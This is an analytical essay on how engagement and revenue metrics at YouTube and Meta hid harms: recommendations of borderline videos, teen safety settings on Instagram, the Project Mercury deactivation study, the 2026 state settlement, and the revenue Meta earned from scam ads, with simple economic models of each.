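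YouTube made this change because of its own analysis, without a scandal or boycott forcing it to. But it also stood to gain, because people who watch for longer see more advertisements. Giving up views for a measure closer to its revenue was easier than accepting a fall in sessions, which Facebook refused to do.

### A billion hours a day

In autumn 2012 YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, roughly ten times the level then. The Information reports that this goal was to outrank all other metrics, including revenue. YouTube reached it by October 2016. *You know what's cool?* (Goodrow, 2017) presented the total as a sign of how much people enjoyed the videos.

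A Bloomberg investigation of April 2019, published in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, describes how such goals reached the engineers. In 2015 YouTube introduced a neural network that predicts what a viewer will watch next. Someone at a conference asked Paul Covington, who co-wrote a paper on the system, how engineers decide what to optimize it for. He answered that "Product", a separate division of YouTube, "tells us that we want to increase this metric".

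Goodrow described YouTube's goal differently in February 2026, when he testified in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) quotes him as saying that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value. In 2012 the company had assumed that people who watched more got more value and were happier.

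### When people watch more and gain less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how that assumption can fail even if a platform cares only about its users' happiness. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

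Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 considers the whole visit, and the model treats its wishes as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a visit:

- Value, v, is the average benefit system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- The outside option, W, is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
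- Span, q, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item makes system 1 go straight on to the next.

The visit has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only while system 1 keeps going, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These give no benefit and cost W each. Adding the phases gives

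items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 avoids the site altogether. The table uses invented numbers, with W = 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
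| Misleading thumbnails | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

When the content becomes harder to stop watching, the user watches 60% more but gains 60% less. More interesting content produces the same rise in viewing, so an A/B test that measured only average session length could not distinguish the two changes. If p rises further, to five-sixths, the user watches ten items and gains nothing. Beyond that point, the user quits. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse without warning.

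Misleading thumbnails make people click more to find what they came for, so clicks double while the benefit falls. Measuring watch time largely solves this problem because people abandon a misleading video within seconds. It doesn't help with videos that leave people wanting to watch more, because people do watch the extra videos.

The videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most valuable, so less moreishness isn't always better. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes what a person gets from later use. Their basic model leaves out addiction, so it could miss harm that builds up over months.

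### Warnings from staff

More than twenty current and recent YouTube employees told Bloomberg that the company's leaders were unable or unwilling to act on warnings about false and extreme videos for fear of reducing engagement. Some engineers called the problem "bad virality". Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had proposed keeping videos that were close to breaking the rules on the site but removing them from recommendations. The head of YouTube policy rejected the proposal.

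In early 2018 a YouTube employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement rivalled that of music, sports and gaming. A person familiar with the executive team didn't recall seeing the exercise. That February, a video calling survivors of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" went viral on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page's recommendations to vetted news sources, but management refused. Bloomberg's source for the refusal didn't know the reason, but said YouTube was then trying to increase viewing of news.

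YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else. In 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had rejected a YouTube plan to pay creators according to engagement. Two people told Bloomberg he feared the plan would feed viewers more of what they already believed, though another said he rejected it because of its complexity.

Whether harmful videos increased watch time at all is also disputed. In a 2021 account of its recommendations, YouTube said that demoting tabloid-style videos had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. It also said it had found no evidence that borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, were more engaging on average. Many advertisers avoid borderline videos, so YouTube loses revenue when people watch them.

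A recommendation system is designed to show a video to the people most likely to watch it, rather than to average viewers. A flat-earth video that bores nearly everyone can still keep a few people watching for hours. Recommending it to them would raise watch time even if flat-earth videos get few views overall.

### The limits on borderline videos

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting miracle cures. The limits applied to less than 1% of the site's content. These videos stayed available in search, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

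YouTube relies on human evaluators, rather than viewers' reactions, to decide which videos count as borderline. The evaluators follow public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each video and doctors to judge medical claims. Machine-learning models then extend their judgements to the rest of the site.

By June, US views of such content from recommendations had fallen by more than 50%, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019). YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from that December, reports that after more than 30 changes, US watch time of this content from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to had dropped by an average of 70%. That figure compares September 17 to October 14 with the start of the limits in January.

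Both figures come from the company. The 70% figure excludes viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites, so total viewing of these videos may have fallen by less. The figure also comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, although a drop that large is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Kelleher (2019) points out in *Up Next* that the announcement came a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation of how recommendations lead people to conspiracy videos. YouTube can't have devised the policy in a day, so the article could at most have affected its timing. But pressure had been building for two years. Advertisers began a boycott in March 2017. That November, YouTube removed thousands of channels or cut off their advertising, which Bloomberg attributes mainly to press coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children. Staff had identified the problem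 with borderline videos and proposed much the same fix by 2016, but YouTube adopted it only after the public criticism.

### What outside audits can check

Researchers often test recommendations with sock puppets, which are automated browsers that imitate users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube no longer offers the data access that made many earlier audits possible. Newer audits collect recommendations directly from the website.

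- *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) studies the 2022 French presidential campaign. Its bots opened YouTube's national news section and followed autoplay through four more videos, and researchers labelled the sources and political orientation of what YouTube recommended.
- *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examines the prominence of what it calls colonial content in Kyrgyzstan, using Kyrgyz-language browsers on local networks.
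- *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tests whether reading 20 political or misleading articles on other sites changes the videos on YouTube's homepage.

The clearest finding about harm comes from an experiment by Eltaher and colleagues on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content faster and more often than those of older users. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) summarises the experiment but gives no separate result for YouTube.

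Audits like these can't confirm the 70% figure, because bots record what YouTube offers, while the figure depends on what people watch. The French study's bots didn't watch the videos, and the tracking study's bots weren't logged in, so neither study shows much about what YouTube recommends to someone with years of viewing history.

### What surveys add

Watch time also includes hours that people regret. YouTube's 2021 account gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. The company therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model trained on these ratings predicts how everyone else would respond. YouTube tests the model on ratings held back from training, but these also come only from people who chose to respond.

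*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that YouTube first added satisfaction to its recommendation system in 2016, before the advertiser boycott. Over the two years to April 2019, it also introduced two company-wide metrics, total time on the site (including time spent on comments) and "quality watch time", which it was still trying to define. Bergen and Shaw link these metrics to a series of scandals and to a wish to make videos more acceptable to advertisers and the public.

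In the example above, suppose every video lasts ten minutes. At the starting point, the user watches for 50 minutes and values all of them. With content that is harder to stop watching, the user watches for 80 minutes and, if the ratings reflect system 2's view, values only the first 50. Valued watch time is 50 minutes in both cases, although the net benefit has fallen from 5 to 2, because the metric leaves out the extra half hour instead of subtracting it. If people rate each video on its merits and not on whether they should have stopped watching by then, valued watch time rises to 80 minutes.

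Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to spend and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. In this example, the comparison would reveal the three unwanted videos. Because surveys produce far less data than viewing logs, the researchers would use them mainly to check when longer sessions are a good sign.

A satisfaction survey, like a thumbs-up for a chatbot, misses falsehoods that the viewer believes. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Such a viewer also counts as well off in the model, because it measures benefit by the viewer's own considered wishes and leaves out harm to others.

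### Whether a better metric exposes hidden failures

YouTube's history offers some support for the hope that a better metric can expose hidden failures. Misleading thumbnails increased clicks but added little watch time. Once YouTube switched its metric from clicks to watch time, its system could correct the problem across the site without anyone inspecting each video.

YouTube staff found the problem before they changed the metric, by looking at what people did after clicking. They had also described borderline videos years before YouTube limited them. YouTube now aims to keep recommended views of such videos below 0.5% of all views, a figure it can calculate only because people decided what to count. In both cases, the new metric helped correct a failure people had already recognised.

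Each new metric rewarded other failures. Watch time favoured videos that are hard to stop watching, and satisfaction surveys can favour videos that mislead viewers but leave them satisfied. Using several measures together should still help, since fewer failures will score well on all of them. YouTube now says it aims for "long-term viewer satisfaction" and lists survey responses among many signals.

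Internal documents from lawsuits suggest that these measures still left some harms uncounted. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, in *YouTube: Addiction Inc.* (2026), quotes a 2018 estimate that about 10% of YouTube's users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. According to a 2019 strategy paper, driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with efforts to improve wellbeing. Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026) quotes a commenter who asked how YouTube measures wellbeing and answered, "we’re not?" The comment was on slides from September 2021, five years after YouTube added satisfaction to its recommendation system.

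The group chooses the most damaging lines, sometimes without enough context. It highlights a 2012 email saying the goal was "viewer addiction", but a YouTube executive testified that the email was about an app for making videos, not watching them. Google has complained about "cherry-picked, decade-old excerpts", according to Newswav, which also reports the 2026 jury verdict against Meta and YouTube. The wellbeing documents are more recent than that and concern YouTube's main product.

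In another document, staff working on teenagers' safety wrote that they didn't know whether YouTube's break and bedtime reminders worked and hadn't "looked too deeply". Under the model, session length would be a poor test. Suppose a break replaces one in ten items in the example with p = 0.75, and has no value, no moreishness and no effect on how much more system 2 wants to watch. The average session shrinks from 8 items to about 7.6, breaks included, while the user's net benefit rises from 2 to about 2.4. A company that judged the reminders by session length would reject them.

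## Instagram's safety settings for teenagers

Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, considered making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default and hiding the number of likes on posts. They found that the company would probably lose users or revenue from each change. Instagram introduced limited versions of both in 2021 and made teenagers' accounts private automatically in 2024. In an August 2026 settlement with 47 states, Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers and limit how long they can spend on its apps.

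Much of the evidence comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, a brief that lawyers for US school districts filed in November 2025. The lawyers quoted internal Meta documents to persuade a judge that their case against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat should go to trial. Carrier Management, a trade publication, reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the lawyers of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

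Some summaries of the documents exaggerate. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025) states that a 2018 survey of 20,000 Facebook users found that 55% had a mild addiction to social media and 3.1% had a severe one. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes the survey's subject as "problematic use". The 3.1% reported serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook and found hard to change. Among teenagers and young adults, the figure was 4 to 6%.

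### Private accounts

Anyone can see the posts on a public Instagram account. Making teenagers' accounts private by default makes it harder for strangers to see their posts, because the owner of a private account approves each follower. Instagram's recommendation system could also connect teenagers with strangers. According to the Tech Oversight Project, an internal audit in 2022 found that the feature suggesting accounts to follow had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day.

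Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* reports an allegation from court filings that Meta explored private accounts for teenagers as early as 2019 but dropped the idea because it feared lower engagement. By 2020 the growth team had estimated that the change would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. Monthly active users are those who use the app at least once a month, so the team expected some teenagers to stop using Instagram altogether. A plausible reason is that people with private accounts make fewer connections and so have less reason to return.

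The Tech Oversight Project presents this estimate as Meta's reason for not protecting minors. The estimate shows that the company had put a number on the loss, but it doesn't prove why executives decided against the change. Teenagers' use did matter to them, since Zuckerberg had wanted time spent by teenagers to be the company's top goal for 2017.

In July 2021, Meta began making Instagram accounts private by default for new users who said they were under 16, according to its *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021). The change left out existing accounts, 16- and 17-year-olds, and children who gave a false age. The Tech Oversight Project also overlooks this change when it dates Meta's first privacy defaults to 2024.

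In September 2024, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which extended the private default to teenagers generally. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. If the growth team's estimate was right, Meta accepted a loss that it had been unwilling to accept in 2020.

The timing suggests that legal pressure played a part. A group of states sued Meta in October 2023. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), from state attorneys general and Meta, describes more than two years of settlement talks before August 2026, so the two sides must have been negotiating by the time Teen Accounts appeared. But the 2021 step came before both the lawsuit and Haugen's disclosures that September, so neither can explain it.

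### Hidden like counts

Instagram had measured the downside of its other proposal in a trial called Project Daisy. People in the trial could see how many likes their own posts received but not the totals on other people's posts. Staff wanted to relieve the pressure to be popular. In earlier research, 37% of teenagers said that fear of getting too few likes or comments was a reason they abandoned a post. The company also wanted to show that it "cares about wellbeing".

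From November 14 to December 25, 2019, Instagram gave the new version to 12% of its monthly users around the world. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* takes these results from the documents that Haugen disclosed:

| Metric | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 points |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% | ±0.19 points |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% | ±0.30 points |
| Share of feed ads that users clicked | −0.61% | ±0.32 points |

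People saw about as many ads in their feeds but clicked on fewer. Daily users, sessions and time spent also fell significantly.

Among teenagers, the falls in daily users, sessions and time spent were not statistically significant, though teenagers did like, comment and follow less. Hiding like counts from teenagers alone might therefore have done Meta little harm. But a real fall is harder to detect in a smaller group, and Instagram was also bad at identifying teenagers. In September 2020 staff warned colleagues to stop using the old model for predicting who was a teenager because it was inaccurate.

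Hiding like counts had small benefits. People who had the new version cared less about likes and were less likely to compare their totals with other people's. A later analysis found that hiding the counts reduced negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after looking at others) by 2%. But users also lost a feature that had helped them find popular posts.

The researchers tentatively recommended a launch in March 2020, calling the decision "a judgment call" and citing praise from policymakers, journalists and academics. The launch didn't happen, and a later document listed the options as going ahead with adjustments or blocking the change because it had failed commercial metrics, including revenue targets. So revenue was a guardrail metric, as sessions had been when Facebook tested demoting posts that users called bad for the world.

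Instagram finally released the feature in May 2021 but left it off by default. It said some people benefited from not seeing like counts while others found it annoying. Since the gain was only 2%, that is a reasonable argument against imposing the change on every adult, but a weaker one for leaving it off for teenagers, the group Instagram most wanted to help.

Facebook dropped its own version. Teenagers there reported similar benefits, but they made up only about 5% of users, and older people had worried little about likes. The test ran only in Australia. The estimated change in revenue was −0.23%, plus or minus 2.29 percentage points, which was much too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as Instagram's.

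### Settings that few teenagers turned on

Making a safety feature optional lets a company offer protection with little effect on its metrics. Suppose a reminder to take a break reduces use by 10% among the teenagers who have it. Teenagers' total use falls by 10% if the reminder is on for everyone, but by only 0.18% if 1.8% turn it on and they use the app as much as other teenagers.

The 10% figure is invented, but the 1.8% figure comes from a document produced by lawyers for the states. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's Take a Break reminders. Adam Mosseri, who took over Instagram in 2018, testified that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Instagram turned them on by default for teenagers in late 2024, and Mosseri said this made the earlier figure "entirely moot".

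Another witness testified that Instagram knew fewer people would use the feature if it wasn't the default, according to The Jerusalem Post. The school districts allege that Meta deliberately designed safety features to be ineffective and rarely used. Stone denied the allegation and called the company's safety work "broadly effective".

OPB's *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited Meta's own documents as support for the states' similar claim that its time-restriction tools were a "public relations stunt", because employees knew that more time on social media was bad for teenagers. In that June 2026 pretrial ruling, she was deciding whether the states had enough evidence for a trial, not whether the claim was true.

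Malwarebytes cites an independent audit from September 2025 in which fewer than one in five of 47 safety features that Instagram had promoted for teenagers worked as described.

### Project Mercury

An A/B test can show which of two versions of an app people use more, but not whether they would be better off without the app. Meta investigated the second question in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen, in a deactivation study code-named Project Mercury. According to internal documents cited by Carrier Management, participants who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less.

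These people's use fell to zero and their reported mood improved, but a dashboard of daily users and time spent would have shown that week only as a loss.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. They also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One researcher privately said that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee feared that if Meta kept quiet, it would look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

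Stone said Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. He may have had a legitimate objection, since people who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, and those who have read that social media is harmful may expect to feel better and report that they do. One week is also too short to show lasting effects. Carrier Management doesn't report the number of participants, the size of the improvement, whether the participants were teenagers, or whether they gave up Instagram.

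Still, if the method was the only problem, Meta had the users and researchers to run a better study, and outside evidence was inconclusive. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* cites work from Oxford, the University of California, Irvine, and other institutions that found little evidence linking social media use to mental health. Meta's own surveys were also mixed. In a 2019 survey, most teenagers said Instagram was good for their mental health, but those who were unsatisfied with their lives were more likely to feel worse because of it.

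### The courts

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Fortune (2026) reports that the award totaled $6 million. The verdict concerned the harm to one person, so it doesn't establish how the apps affect teenagers on average.

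That August, New Mexico also won a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta, according to EPIC, a privacy group. A judge there ordered some design changes as well.

The states' case went to trial in Oakland on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, accusing Meta of encouraging compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data on children under 13. The jury's verdict would have been advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers would have decided whether Meta was liable. But the two sides settled on August 26, before the jury reached a verdict or Zuckerberg testified. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day.

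Meta admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that its conduct had been reasonable and lawful. No court in the states' case has ruled on whether Meta put growth ahead of teenagers' safety. The June ruling came closest to such a finding. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that the judge found Meta had not met the parental notice and consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied, and left whether it applied to be decided at trial.

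The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which will receive up to $17.1 billion over ten years. The maximum is less than a tenth of Meta's revenue for 2025. Meta's total of about $18 billion includes a separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion.

### What the settlement does to the metrics

The settlement's main terms, most of which last ten years, appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and in Meta's announcement (2026). The last column is an estimate of which metrics each term will reduce.

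| Subject | What Meta must do for users under 18 | Metric likely to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Stop use after two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts the limit | Time spent |
| Night | Block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | Sessions and time spent |
| Notifications | Mute most of them at night and during school hours | Sessions |
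| Like counts | Hide them | Ad clicks and revenue, judging by the 2019 trial |
| Private accounts | Keep them as the default | Monthly active teenagers, if the growth team was right |
| Feed and autoplay | Offer a feed without personalised recommendations, and a way to turn off autoplay | Little, unless teenagers or parents choose these options |

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block.

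The daily limit reduces time spent without necessarily reducing the number of users. In an invented example, 60% of teenagers spend 45 minutes a day on Instagram, 30% spend 100 minutes and 10% spend four hours, for an average of 81 minutes. A two-hour limit affects only the heaviest users and lowers the average by 15%, to 69 minutes, but every teenager still counts as a daily user. The growth team's forecast for private accounts, by contrast, predicted a loss of users.

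The limit therefore targets the heavy use that engagement metrics reward most. Unless a parent lifts it, an engineer who makes the feed harder to stop watching can no longer get a third hour of viewing from a teenager, but could still get more time from the many teenagers who spend less than two hours.

The optional feed has the same weakness as the early break reminders. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, called the feed a missed opportunity because few users change their default settings. She also objected that users dislike chronological feeds, which may do little for their safety or autonomy, and would have preferred to let people choose which subjects and accounts their feed prioritises (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

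All of these protections depend on Meta recognising which users are under 18, so it must also improve how it estimates age. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that this would mean collecting more data on everyone.

An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years, with access to Meta's data, systems and staff. The auditor will report to the attorneys general and publish summaries. Meta must also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation that will study teenagers' wellbeing. Outsiders will then be able to examine harms that Meta's usage metrics leave out, and Meta won't be able to end that research by cancelling a project, as it did with Mercury.

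### Why Meta wants its rivals to join

Meta used its announcement to urge TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, arguing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". If a limit leads a teenager to move an hour a day from Instagram to TikTok, the teenager's total use stays the same and Meta loses that hour to a competitor. Its appeal therefore serves both teenagers' safety and its own business.

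This competition also helps explain why a company might reject a safety feature it believes in. If only one app limits use, it loses users' time to the others. If all of them limit use, each still loses some time, but none gains at another's expense.

The settlement gives the states a reason to seek similar terms from TikTok and YouTube. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if those companies adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments. If they do, Meta's own night block will be extended to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If they don't, Meta has to keep the daily limit and night block for five years instead of ten.

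Meta's daily limit would also drop from two hours to one, but it would then apply to each app separately. A teenager who uses only Instagram would get half as much time as the current limit allows, while one who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing. A teenager could still spend four hours a day on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, with an hour on each.

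The states may find it hard to force Meta's rivals to agree. Critics of the settlement argue that Meta could accept some of its terms voluntarily, but that courts would strike those terms down as unconstitutional if a state imposed them by law. AEI, a think tank, also lists the criticism that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation", with Meta helping to write rules for its competitors. An expert who spoke to Scientific American thought TikTok and YouTube had every incentive to join anyway, because the states could sue them next.

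## Scam advertising at Meta and the profit in leaving a defect alone

On November 6, 2025, Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz that drew on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. In late 2024, Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion. The article and other reporting on Meta by Horwitz and Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the reporting.

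In several of the earlier cases, the company's metrics didn't measure the harm, but Meta's staff had estimated how much the harmful ads earned. The company still planned to remove only some of them.

Scam ads improve Meta's advertising metrics because the company records the payments as revenue and the clicks as interest. Its ad personalisation system then learns from those clicks. According to the documents, users who click on a scam ad are likely to see more scam ads.

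Meta's AI tools can also improve scam ads. In November 2025 Horwitz tested the company's rules with ads that promised a return of 10% a week. Its Advantage+ feature suggested ten variants with new pictures and text, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta encouraged him to approve them all so that its system could test them and spend his money on the ones that performed best, but he declined.

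### What Meta knew and what it allowed

The $16 billion projection covered ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. Meta also estimated that it showed users about 15 billion scam ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these alone earned it about $7 billion a year.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Let B be the benefit of removing a scammer and L the loss from banning an honest business. If q is the probability of fraud, a ban is worthwhile when qB > (1 − q)L, so 95% is the right threshold if L is 19 times B. If 100 advertisers were each 90% likely to be scammers, Meta would have kept about 90 scammers to spare about ten honest businesses.

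Meta may not have reasoned this way. It gave advertisers below the threshold a milder penalty by charging them more in its ad auctions, which deterred some but earned Meta more from those who stayed. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said scam reports fell and ad revenue dipped slightly in tests of these "penalty bids", which is evidence against the suspicion that Meta introduced them to make money. Meta also gave big spenders more leeway. It blocked a small advertiser after at least eight flags for financial fraud, but some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

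In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," its manager wrote. Scam ads with a higher legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, so the team could have blocked ads worth less than 4% of that income before reaching the limit. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit. Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

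Meta could have removed much more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's revenue from China. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, citing a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

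Stone also said that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not provide a better one. Meta planned to reduce the share from 10.1% of revenue in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone said user reports of scam ads had already fallen by 58% in 18 months. That is some evidence of progress, though people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023 staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers messaging users.

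### When fixing a profitable defect pays

Suppose a defect earns a firm a profit of π. With probability p, a court or regulator makes the firm pay L, and the firm loses custom worth r by leaving the defect alone. The firm gains by fixing it only if

π < pL + r.

Meta's staff considered fines for scam ads certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion. In November 2024 they wrote that revenue from ads with a higher legal risk almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

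With π at $7 billion a year, p at 1 and L at $1 billion, Meta would gain by removing the ads only if they cost it more than $6 billion a year in lost business, or over 3.6% of its 2024 revenue. This calculation makes the harsh assumption that Meta pays the full fine every year.

This calculation overstates π because it treats revenue as profit and assumes that nothing replaces the scam ads. When Meta removes an ad from an auction, another bidder usually takes the slot. If honest ads filled the vacant slots at 80% of the price, an invented figure, removing the scams would cost $1.4 billion a year, and $0.4 billion in lost business would be enough to make removing them more profitable than keeping them.

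Verifying every advertiser's identity would have been a broader fix. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. The company chose what staff called a "reactive only" stance and would accept universal verification only if lawmakers required it.

Taiwan's government told Meta that it would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. About $342 million of Meta's annual advertising revenue in Taiwan came from ads that broke Meta's own rules, so 1,900 fines would have equalled a year's revenue from those ads. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers. The Taiwanese ministry responsible says that its stricter rules reduced investment scam ads by 96%, though it also introduced an AI system to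 detect them and a portal for reporting them.

When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, part of the harm moved to other countries, where its system showed the same ads more often and Meta could still earn money from them. Meta's staff concluded that verification had to be worldwide to reduce fraud rather than relocate it.

A firm can also lower p instead of fixing the defect. In Japan, Meta learned that regulators were judging its performance by searching its public library of ads. Staff found the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that appeared, until they found none for four days in a row. Japan did not make verification compulsory, and Meta adopted the tactic in other countries. Stone pointed out that the deleted ads disappeared from Facebook and Instagram too. But those searches no longer returned a fair sample of what users saw,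 another case of a measure becoming less useful once it became a target.

### Penalties since the investigation

The states' August 2026 settlement with Meta over teen social media addiction gives an idea of how large L can be. Including the separate deal with Texas, it will cost Meta at most about $18 billion over ten years, or $1.8 billion a year. *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* (So, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. The annual payment is less than 0.9% of that, and the share falls to about 0.6% if TikTok and YouTube refuse to join.

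The payments look smaller next to revenue than they would next to profit, and the settlement also limits how long teenagers can use Meta's apps. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%*, reports that Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter of 2026, when its ad revenue was $63.1 billion.

A judge has since imposed a much larger penalty, ordering Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that the company had misled people about privacy and content moderation (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy*, 2026). That is over 12% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The total is so high because the jury counted more than 43 million violations (Compton, *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*, 2026). The average penalty per violation is less than $600. Meta plans to appeal.

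Meta could face similar penalties over scam ads. Rhode Island sued the company over them on October 22, 2026, becoming the first US state to do so. California's Santa Clara County had filed a similar suit in May. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that the state wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers and the return of Meta's profits from the ads. Meta called the suit "unfounded".

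Requiring a firm that loses in court to hand over its profit π and pay a further penalty F would change the condition, because L would then equal π + F. If the firm loses no business, fixing the defect is more profitable when p is greater than π/(π + F). If F equals π, that means fixing it is more profitable for a firm that expects to lose more than half the time. If F is zero, the two choices are equally profitable only when the firm is certain to lose.

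In the United States, p is hard to estimate because Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America disputes Meta's claim to Section 230 immunity. In another case, two financial professionals sued Meta because scammers had impersonated them in ads. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling". Rhode Island accuses Meta of helping to create the scam ads as well as running them, which may be the better argument if Meta's own AI wrote some of the text.

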